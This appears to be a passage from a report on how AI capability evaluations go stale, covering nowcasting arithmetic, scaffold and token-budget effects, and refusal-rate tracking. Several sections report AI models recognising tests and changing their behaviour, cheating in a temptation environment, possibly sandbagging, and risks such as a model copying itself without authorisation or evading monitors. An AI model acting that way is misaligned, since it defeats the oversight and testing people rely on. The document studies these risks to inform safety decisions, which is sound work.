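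For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models Anthropic chose as the turning point. Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It had interviewed the people responsible for the improvements it could identify, who said the improvements came from human research with little help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were commercially sensitive.

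Anthropic also pointed out that the measurement is backward-looking. If AI sped up the work that led to Mythos Preview, the help came from earlier models. Any effect of Mythos Preview itself would appear only in its successors.

In April, a one-time jump would have looked the same as a lasting acceleration. Later models helped distinguish the two. Anthropic's next analysis put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this was probably a one-time jump that raised the trend line, after which progress continued at the old pace.

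If the rate of improvement doubled today, the best model four months from now would be about 4.5 points above the old trend. The AECI for Claude Mythos 5.1 was 162.0, with a 95% range of 158.2 to 169.0, so the lower bound was 3.8 points below the estimate. With errors of that size, Anthropic could only just tell that the new model was above the old trend, and would need at least one more generation to find out whether the rate had changed.

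Part of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard tests. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and the company said choosing other reasonable benchmarks could make the model's jump look larger or smaller.

Anthropic also uses an internal test called CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mowshowitz reports that, in the August Risk Report, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model scored 62.8%. Scores do not always match experience. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, even though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work.

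The company also keeps internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its research, and leaves many of them out of its public reports. In September it said these measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research, but warned that they lag and are poorly suited to detecting very recent acceleration.

Surveys are faster, but converting them into a rate of progress is difficult. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this less than doubled the overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the gain was that large, but estimates that if AI did make research labour 4 times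 faster, progress would be 1.75 times as fast.

The two estimates define productivity slightly differently, but they still differ greatly. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, Redwood Research's estimate implies that a speed-up of about 5.6 times would double progress, while Anthropic's implies that it would take about 40 times. A survey result of 10 times would be well above Redwood Research's threshold but far below Anthropic's.

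The surveys could be better. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it found that the summary of one survey had counted a missing answer as negative. It recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and more use of leading indicators, which would give earlier warning of a change.

Anthropic's rule also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed, and the company relied on this provision when it determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. A nowcast would suit such a rule because it could give the probability that the current rate is above the limit. The 2026 system cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 instead give a verdict and describe the company's confidence in it.

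### A worked example

Suppose a government plans to tighten security rules once the best AI models have a 50% time horizon of 32 hours on cyber tasks. Six months ago, a full test of the best model at the time gave a horizon of 8 hours. The numbers in this example are invented, except the doubling time of 4.7 months, which is AISI's February 2026 figure for cyber tasks.

The calculation is easiest in doublings, using the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours. The old result of 8 hours is 2³, so it becomes 3.0, and the 32-hour threshold becomes 5.0. The test had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the true value was probably within half a doubling of the result.

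1. Add the drift. Six months at a doubling time of 4.7 months is 6/4.7, or 1.28 doublings, so the prediction for today is 4.28, or about 19 hours.
2. Add the uncertainty. The drift has a standard deviation of 0.6, because progress may have been faster or slower than the trend. Variances add, so the total is 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61, and the standard deviation is 0.78.
3. Bring in new evidence. The newest model takes a quick benchmark, and its score corresponds to a horizon of 5.5, or about 45 hours. This conversion is rough, with a standard deviation of 0.8 and a variance of 0.64.
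4. Calculate the weight on the benchmark. It is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.64), or 0.49.
5. Update the estimate. The new value is 4.28 + 0.49 × (5.5 − 4.28), which is 4.87, or about 29 hours. The standard deviation falls to 0.56.

On the old test alone, the chance that the frontier has passed the 32-hour threshold is almost zero, because the threshold is 4 standard deviations above the result. Allowing for six months of drift raises the chance to 18%, and adding the benchmark raises it to 41%. The government's best estimate is still below the threshold, but the 90% range for the horizon is about 15 to 55 hours, so it would be unwise to act as if the threshold were far away.

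The same calculation could set the date of the next full test. If the uncertainty in the drift builds up steadily and no other evidence arrives, the chance that capability has passed the 32-hour threshold reaches 1% after about two and a half months and 10% after about five. A government that wanted to retest before the chance reached 10% would need results within about five months. This is better than testing at fixed intervals because it accounts for how close the last result was to the threshold and how fast capability is improving.

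Several assumptions have a large effect on the answer. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Estimated horizon | Chance of being above 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 29 hours | 41% |
| The doubling time is 8 months | 24 hours | 24% |
| The benchmark's standard deviation is 1.6 | 23 hours | 24% |
| The benchmark overstates the horizon by a factor of 2, and analysts correct for this | 21 hours | 14% |

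The last row is the most worrying, because analysts may not know that a correction is needed. A developer might have trained its model on similar tasks, raising the benchmark score more than the ability to carry out a real attack. The example assumes that the benchmark's error is random, with no tendency to be too high or too low, and unrelated to the errors in the old test and the drift. If the full test and the benchmark reward the same narrow skill, they can both be wrong in the same direction, and the true uncertainty is greater than 0.56.

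The calculation also assumes that progress is fairly smooth and that errors follow a bell curve. AI capabilities often jump when a company releases a new model, as they did with Mythos Preview. A more realistic nowcast would allow for occasional large jumps, which would widen the range, especially at the top. It would also need to use the same kinds of tasks, the same success rate and comparable token budgets throughout. Finally, the calculation assumes that 32 hours is the right threshold, which depends on evidence about real attacks that a nowcast of horizons does not provide.

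For a decision about one released model, the first step should replace the drift of 1.28 with any gains since the test from new tools, new prompts and larger token budgets.

### The records a nowcast would need

The arithmetic is easy, and the main obstacle is data. Each test result would need a record of:

- the exact model and checkpoint, and whether its safeguards were on
- the dates of the test, of its publication and of the model's release
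- the scaffold, tools, token budget and number of attempts
- the version of the benchmark and of its grading rules
- the result on each task, as well as the average

The last two items matter because testers correct and extend their tests. In April 2026, Anthropic found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, so its new scores might not match its earlier published ones. It later added problems to CoBench, so the new scores weren't directly comparable with those in the August Risk Report. With results for each task, analysts could recalculate old scores under the new rules or compare models only on the problems they had all attempted.

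Analysts would also have to keep every old version of the data. Anthropic recalculates the whole AECI each time it adds models, so earlier scores shift slightly. It has started testing the method fairly by refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because most of the benchmarks are private.

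Quick tests are useful for a nowcast only if some models have taken both the quick and slow tests. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index have many models in common, but dangerous-capability evaluations have far fewer, and developers often drop a test once their models pass it. Someone would have to pay to run new tests on old models and to keep running a few old tests on new ones, even though neither alone would reveal much about the latest model.

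Much of the evidence would have to come from inside companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effect this is having. Several are simple to collect, such as the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing between uses, and which actions its AI systems have permission to take. Others require more work, including controlled trials that compare people with AI and reviews of mistakes that human overseers missed. Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together because none tracks automation perfectly.

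Companies may refuse to publish figures that could help their competitors. For the more sensitive measures, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. A government could then base its nowcast on better data than the public has. But outsiders would find the nowcast harder to check, unless the government recorded each estimate when it was made and later published it alongside the full test results.

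## The view that decisions should not rest on capability estimates

A nowcast can be no more reliable than the tests it is based on. Supporters of the fourth view think this is a more fundamental problem than outdated results, because even an up-to-date test cannot show that a model is safe. They would still run tests, since a high score can prove that a danger exists, but they would not let a developer leave out protections because of a low score.

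### Why a low score does not prove inability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, make the argument most fully in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A model that breaks into a system during a test clearly has that ability. If it fails, the testers may not have found the right prompt, tool or scaffold, and they have no principled way to tell.

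Their main example is a public test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. After another team built a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when it had several, so the first score was far below the model's limit.

Testing the separate steps of an attack can still underestimate what a model could do. Models can pick up skills from the material they read while working, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails at every step might learn what it lacks during a real attempt.

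Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception. Tests could in principle rule out misuse by people, provided that the testers are better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. Testers have some advantages, such as being able to use and fine-tune versions without safety training. These advantages may be enough against amateurs but may not be enough against governments. Governments keep their skills secret, so testers can't check whether they have matched them. If the weights leak, attackers can do almost everything the testers can.

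The exception also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester has found. Developers can't count on a warning sign appearing before a dangerous ability either, because a new training method could produce both at the same time.

A model's failure on a test can be evidence that it lacks an ability, though not proof. If several skilled teams try different tools and fine-tuned versions of the model and all of them fail, the model is less likely to have the ability than it seemed before. How much less likely depends on how often such tests miss an ability that a model has.

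When the American and British government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1, they told readers not to take the results as showing whether the system was safe or suitable for release. They had measured its capabilities in a limited set of areas at one point in time.

### METR's position on testing before release

For most products, safety tests protect the buyer, as crash tests do for cars. In January 2025, METR argued that AI models are different because they can be dangerous before the public has access to them. Apollo Research, which also objects to testing only at the end of development, says that a model inside the company that built it could, for example, set up an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with the training of its successor.

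The following month, METR (2025) judged that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, but said that its own tests and the results OpenAI had shared were not enough to establish this. METR based its confidence mainly on a general understanding of what models could do at the time.

METR still tests models before release, but it now treats the tests as one part of a broader risk assessment. In November 2025, it described how its work on GPT-5 had led it to extend such assessments across the industry (METR, 2025). In June 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested before had solved, and METR could not establish a bound.

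METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It relied on the general trend, its knowledge of earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. By its November review, METR had much more information, including a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report.

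METR therefore agrees with the fourth view that testing a model before release is not enough. But it still uses capability estimates, since its conclusion about Mythos 5 was a judgement about what the model could not do.

### The shortage of hard tests

To rule out an ability, testers need tasks that the best models fail, and these are becoming expensive. Suppose a tester wants 50 new tasks that would each take an expert 40 hours, and pays two experts to attempt each one. The experts' 4,000 hours would cost $400,000 at $100 an hour, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

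The work also takes time. If it takes eight months and the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.2 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.7 in the meantime. Tasks that were five times as long as the horizon at the start would be only about 1.3 times as long by the end.

Developers have turned to other kinds of evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on the tests Anthropic had used to rule out its next level of risk. The company therefore surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully replace a junior colleague. A survey like this is quick and draws on real experience, but outsiders have reason to be wary when a company polls its own staff about its own product.

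Testers can also use unsolved research problems, which they don't have to invent. But each works only once, because later models may see the published solution in training. A model's failure to solve a famous problem is also weak evidence of whether it could help with an ordinary cyberattack.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a hard test may mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model might respond. It might behave more safely than it would in real use, or it might deliberately do badly on a capability test, which is known as sandbagging. Sandbagging directly threatens a safety case based on a low score.

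More AI models are recognising when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic checks for test recognition in records of its automated behaviour tests, using tools that read a model's internal activity. It found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of the records, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

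Two experiments measured the effect on behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in them. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Its performance moved one way when the stated purpose was right and the other way when it was wrong.

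In the other experiment, a model behaved better when told about the test. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The line hints at what the test measures, which may explain why it had an effect when OpenAI's plain statement did not. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and used only one environment, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier tests.

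Both experiments measured how models behave, and neither found a model hiding a skill, so they are better evidence against using tests to predict a model's behavior than against using them to measure its ability. Still, a developer that relies on a low score needs some reason to believe the model was trying. Fine-tuning on worked examples may bring out a hidden skill, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this fails for kinds of attack nobody has invented, because there are no examples to train on.

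### What decisions would rest on instead

On the fourth view, a developer would assume that any frontier model might be dangerous and release it only if the protections around it were good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection that could serve this purpose. The company isolates models during research, monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds safeguards against misuse when it releases them to the public. It also has a process for responding to and disclosing incidents.

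Monitoring has an advantage over testing because it observes the model in actual use, with whatever tools people have connected to it. If someone builds a better scaffold next month, a monitor can detect the results even if nobody predicted them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

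However, evidence about safeguards can go out of date too. Developers commonly have one AI model check another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such checks possible are weakening. A monitor that worked well on last year's models may miss more on this year's. A more capable model may also be better at getting around its safeguards, so developers need some idea of how capable it is before they can judge how strong those safeguards must be.

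Outsiders would also find these decisions hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra worries that people are already discussing how to audit companies' safety claims when those claims are not yet structured clearly enough to verify. Anthropic says its outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, which helps with conflicts of interest but doesn't give the evaluators an agreed standard to apply.

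### When safeguards are worth their cost

Safeguards block some legitimate users, slow down research and take up staff time, so a developer cannot put the strictest ones on every model. Deciding which models need them requires at least a rough estimate of what each model can do.

An invented example shows how the estimate enters the decision. A developer is about to release a model that matches the frontier. If the model is above the danger threshold and the developer releases it without safeguards, the loss is 100. Safeguards cost 30 and remove that loss completely. If p is the chance that the model is above the threshold, the expected costs are:

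release without safeguards: 100p

release with safeguards: 30

Safeguards are worth adding when p is greater than 30%. In the earlier nowcast example, allowing for six months of progress gave a chance of 18%, so the developer should release the model without safeguards. The new benchmark result raised the chance to 41%, so the developer should add them. The old test alone gave a chance of almost zero, and a developer relying on it would release the model without safeguards. If the true chance is 41%, that mistake increases the expected loss by 11 (41 − 30).

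The same numbers show how much a new test is worth. A perfect test would let the developer pay for safeguards only when the model needed them, at an average cost of 30p. The value of the test is the saving compared with the best decision the developer could make without it:

value = min(100p, 30) − 30p

At a probability of 41%, the best decision without a test costs 30 on average and the best decision with one costs 12.3, so the test is worth up to 17.7. At 18%, those costs are 18 and 5.4, so the test is worth up to 12.6. A test that cost 15 in fees and delay would therefore be worth running at 41% but not at 18%.

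Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the last column of the table assumes a test that misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Chance of being above the threshold | Best decision without a new test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero (old test alone) | Release without safeguards | Almost nothing | 0 |
| 18% | Release without safeguards | 12.6 | 7.6 |
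| 41% | Add safeguards | 17.7 | 10.2 |
| 90% | Add safeguards | 3.0 | 0 |

A developer with a stale estimate may therefore also miss the reason to test again. If it still believes the chance is almost zero, it will think a new test is a waste of money, and would dismiss an alarm from an imperfect test as a mistake. This matters even when the old estimate happens to lead to the right decision. If the chance is actually 18%, the developer is right to release without safeguards, but it has missed out on a test worth up to 12.6.

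The example also shows when the fourth view is right. If the test missed 60% of dangerous models instead of 20%, a pass would lower the chance only from 41% to 32%, still above 30%. The developer should then add safeguards whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that today's tests often miss dangerous abilities, many low scores should not change the decision.

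The decision also depends on costs. If an unprotected release would cause a loss of 1,000, safeguards are worth using whenever the chance is above 3%, so estimates of 18% and 41% lead to the same decision. When the possible harm is very large and safeguards cost little, a developer can reasonably protect every frontier model without a precise estimate. But it still needs to know that the chance is above 3%, and a developer relying on the old test would think it was far lower.

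Safeguards also rarely remove the whole loss. If they remove a share e of it, they are worth their cost only when p is greater than 0.3/e. If e is 70%, that threshold is about 43%, so safeguards would no longer be worth their cost when p is 41%. Releasing the model without them would still carry an expected loss of 41, which may be a reason not to release it at all.

### Decisions that cannot be reversed

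Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor or recall the model. This rules out most of what the fourth view relies on, so the developer's main decision is whether to publish the weights at all.

Suppose the loss of 100 and the safeguards' cost of 30 would both build up evenly over a year. A developer releases a model without safeguards when it has an 18% chance of being above the threshold, keeps it on its own servers, and runs a perfect test after three months. If the model is above the threshold, the developer has lost 25 by then and spends 22.5 on safeguards for the rest of the year, a total of 47.5. Leaving out the cost of the test, the expected cost is 18% of this, or about 8.6. If the developer publishes the weights instead, it can't correct the mistake, and the expected cost is the full 18. Being able to add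 safeguards later is worth less if the harm could come all at once, as it might with a biological attack.

Later enhancements can also change the decision. Suppose there is an 18% chance that the model is dangerous now and, if it is not, a 20% chance that new tools will make it dangerous. The total chance is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.2, or about 34%. If holding back the weights means losing benefits worth 30, the developer should hold them back, even though a test of the current model would favour publishing.

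Withholding a model's weights prevents less harm if attackers can already download an equally capable model. The developer may then be giving up the benefits of publication for very little extra safety. To find out, the developer needs an estimate of its own model's capabilities and an up-to-date estimate of what the best downloadable models can do.

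## How much tested models have gained afterwards

Whether a safety margin is enough depends on how much a model improves between its test and the decision based on it. Researchers have separately measured the effects of further training, larger token budgets, better scaffolds, changed safeguards and the arrival of newer models.

### GPT-4's gains from training and scaffolding

In 2024, METR ran an experiment to find out how large a safety margin should be. It collected 195 tasks for AI agents, such as building a small web server, repairing a broken one or answering hard questions using a browser. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens.

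METR first compared versions of GPT-4 using the same simple scaffold. The raw version, which had only been through initial training, succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, succeeded on 30% (±6 points). This gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffold.

METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, again with a margin of error of 6 points, but the rise was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained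 it competently to work as an agent.

The 25-point gain from post-training mainly shows the risk of testing a raw model and releasing a finished one. Companies now usually test versions close to the finished product, so their results already include most of this gain. OpenAI added only part of it after releasing GPT-4, between March 2023 and the June update.

The 8-point gain is closer to what a margin has to cover, because a customer or an attacker could have made the same improvements. It may be too low, because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, whereas someone with stolen weights could do more. Also, only two of the tasks were about cybersecurity, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement in dangerous skills than in everyday ones. On the other hand, METR picked tasks that it expected agents of the time to find neither trivial nor impossible, which tends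 to exaggerate differences between agents.

### Larger token budgets

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but newer models can make use of far more. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the AI security company Irregular ran on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the agent). Both used software that condenses the record of earlier work so that a model can keep going after filling its working memory.

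Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually set. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve a further 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Older models gained less from larger budgets. A developer that used the older models to estimate the effect of extra computation would therefore have allowed too small a margin for the newer ones.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

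success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. At that rate, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would record 18%, and an attacker who spent 200 million would reach 41%. If the danger threshold were 25%, the tester would wrongly conclude that the model was below it.

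The extra computation is cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Attackers on a small budget can also do better than simply trying again. On a set of hacking challenges, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that repeatedly refining an agent's instructions helped more than giving it repeated attempts.

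A low token budget is a form of weak elicitation, but it also leaves room for later gains if prices fall or an attacker spends more than the testers did. Testers can address this by using a large budget and checking whether the score is still rising at the end. If it is, the developer can extend the curve to estimate how much margin it needs, although the curve must flatten somewhere below 100%.

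This result may apply mainly to cyber tasks. AISI and Irregular made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and they could not fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. METR found a different pattern on its own tasks, which are largely software-related. Raising the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon when it used Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming (METR, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026).

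### A newer checkpoint under the same name

The two AISI tests of Claude Mythos Preview measure the effect of further training. Both used the attack range "The Last Ones". Its 32 steps include finding a way through the network, stealing passwords and copying data from a protected database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

The newer checkpoint that AISI tested in May finished the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in April, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, up from none. AISI reported that the April version completed an average of 22 steps on "The Last Ones" and got stuck in the office systems of "Cooling Tower" before reaching the industrial ones.

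If the two checkpoints were equally good and together finished "The Last Ones" in nine of 20 attempts, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. Including "Cooling Tower" lowers the chance of such a large combined rise to about 3%, assuming AISI also made ten attempts at it in April. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The reported score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" also rose, from 2 of 10 in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* to 3 of 10 in AISI's May post, which didn't mention a new version. One extra success could easily be chance.

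Even if the success rate did double, the model may have become only slightly more reliable. Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard and the model gets one chance at each. To finish 30% of the time, it must succeed at each step 96.3% of the time, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. To finish 60% of the time, it needs 98.4%. That improvement of about 2 points per step would be hard to notice in a test of single skills, yet it doubles the chance of completing the attack. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry them, so this is a rough estimate. Still, a margin of a few points on short tasks may be too small for a long attack.

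The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Anthropic also rolled out the newer checkpoint to its partners. The April evaluation was out of date for them. Anthropic knew it had replaced the checkpoint, so a rule requiring a new test after further training would have caught the change. A margin could have covered it too, but only if the company had estimated in advance how much the extra training would help with long attacks.

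### Better scaffolds for an unchanged model

Outsiders cannot retrain a model that runs on its developer's servers, but they can build a better scaffold for it. Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench Hard show how much difference this can make. In this test, an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. The benchmark's team had compared models using its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a version that used Claude Code. The table gives the scores, which *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported in December 2025.

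| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

Opus 4.5 scored higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, and running the whole test cost $87 instead of more than $150, according to the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The team was unsure why the gain was so large. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or detailed instructions that had helped weaker models may have hindered a stronger one.

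After the team corrected grading errors and removed an impossible task, the score with Claude Code rose again, from 78% to 95%. Those 17 points came from repairing the test, so comparing 42% with 95% would overstate how much the scaffold helped.

Further corrections shrank the gap for Opus 4.5. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. They fixed or removed these, added ten new tasks and ran the models again. Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, a difference of 8 points. However, GPT-5.4 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 95% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Opus 4.6 scored higher with CORE-Agent (100%) than with Claude Code (92%). These comparisons are imperfect because some runs also used different reasoning settings.

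Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why the scores differed. When a paper's code broke, the model running in Codex usually tried to find and repair the fault, an approach that worked 95% of the time across all scaffolds. With CORE-Agent, it more often abandoned the code and wrote its own, which worked 68% of the time.

An average score can also understate what someone could do with several scaffolds. Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 82% with a third scaffold, OpenCode, but the two scaffolds gave different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. With the best scaffold for each task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each have solved all 39. An attacker can often tell when an attempt has failed and switch to another scaffold. A developer that wants to know what attackers can do should therefore count a task as solved if any of the scaffolds solves it.

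Other studies have found effects ranging from almost nothing to 28 points:

- *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on questions written for AI assistants. The choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7 by as much as 28 points on the harder questions. The researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, and the results contradicted this.
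- *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates on programming tasks differed by no more than 8 points, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.
- METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5. It found no significant difference in time horizon for either model.

METR's result is surprising because the same model, Opus 4.5, gained 36 points on CORE-Bench. The most likely reason is that METR was already using a good scaffold, so there was less to gain. METR also points out that companies designed Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work, while the models in its tests have to work alone. With Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a task by offering further help, even though no user was present.

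Scaffolds also affect some benchmarks more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds. The reliability score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on a web browsing test, with wide uncertainty. A developer that has measured a scaffold's effect on programming tasks should not assume the same effect on cyberattacks.

Small tests can exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point difference between scaffolds for GPT-4o on 15 customer service tasks, so the difference came from only four tasks. When the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice with the same set-up, its score went from 73% to 87%.

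Most of this evidence reflects weak elicitation on the day of the test rather than later gains. Claude Code already existed when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so the benchmark's team could have used it from the start. The older models in the table are a better guide to later gains. Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven months old when it gained 14 points from Carlini's scaffold, and Claude Opus 4.1 was about four months old when it lost 9. But CORE-Agent may not have been the best scaffold available when those two models came out, so even the 14-point gain may be partly due to weak elicitation in the original test.

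If nobody changes the scaffold, a model's ability seems to stay much the same. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day, using a fixed version of Claude Code. Its accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. This personal project lasted only a month and could not have detected a change smaller than about 3.5 points.

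### Safeguards that change after release

A developer can change what a model lets people do without changing the model's ability. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests this for biology. Experts wrote 398 high-risk prompts that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users, and 144 prompts about harmless biology or borderline topics that it should answer. The researchers gave each prompt to each model ten times, and three other AI models judged whether each answer contained what the user had asked for.

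The team tested 52 models, most of them only once. In July 2026, they retested one leading model from each of four companies, only weeks after the first run. Since then, SecureBio, where most of the team works, has repeated the test regularly on a wider range of models. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the first results. The table combines both sets of results.

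| Model | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High-risk prompts refused | 46% (May) | 74% (July) |
| GPT-5.5 | High-risk prompts refused | 67% (May) | 52% (July) |
| Grok 4.20 | High-risk prompts refused | 80% (May) | 68% (July) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | High-risk prompts refused | 95% (May) | 95% (July) |
| Grok 4.7 | High-risk prompts refused | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) |
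| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless or borderline prompts answered | 37% (29 October) | 57% (5 November) |

Google's change made Gemini 3.1 Pro safer on this measure. In May the model itself made all the refusals, but in July almost all of them came from separate filtering software. It answered harmless questions as often as before. Anthropic's change made Opus 5.5 more useful without an obvious loss of safety, since it still refused about 99% of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio also attributes the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to their filters.

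GPT-5.5 and the two Grok models became more permissive. GPT-5.5 answered about a third of the high-risk prompts in May and nearly half in July. Someone who relied on the May result in July would have overestimated the model's protections, even if it had become no more capable in biology.

These scores do not measure danger directly. BioTIER counts a reply as an answer even if it is wrong or useless. The high-risk set includes 149 prompts about research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to discuss. The test uses single questions in their plain form, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) or long conversations that lead up to a dangerous request. A model with a high score could therefore still be easy for a determined attacker to exploit.

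Developers cannot account for this kind of change by adding a margin to a capability score. If a company judged a model safe to release because it would refuse most dangerous requests, it has to recheck this each time it adjusts its filters. These checks are quick because they use written prompts and other models grade most of the answers. Outsiders can run them too, and they need to, because companies often adjust their filters without announcing it.

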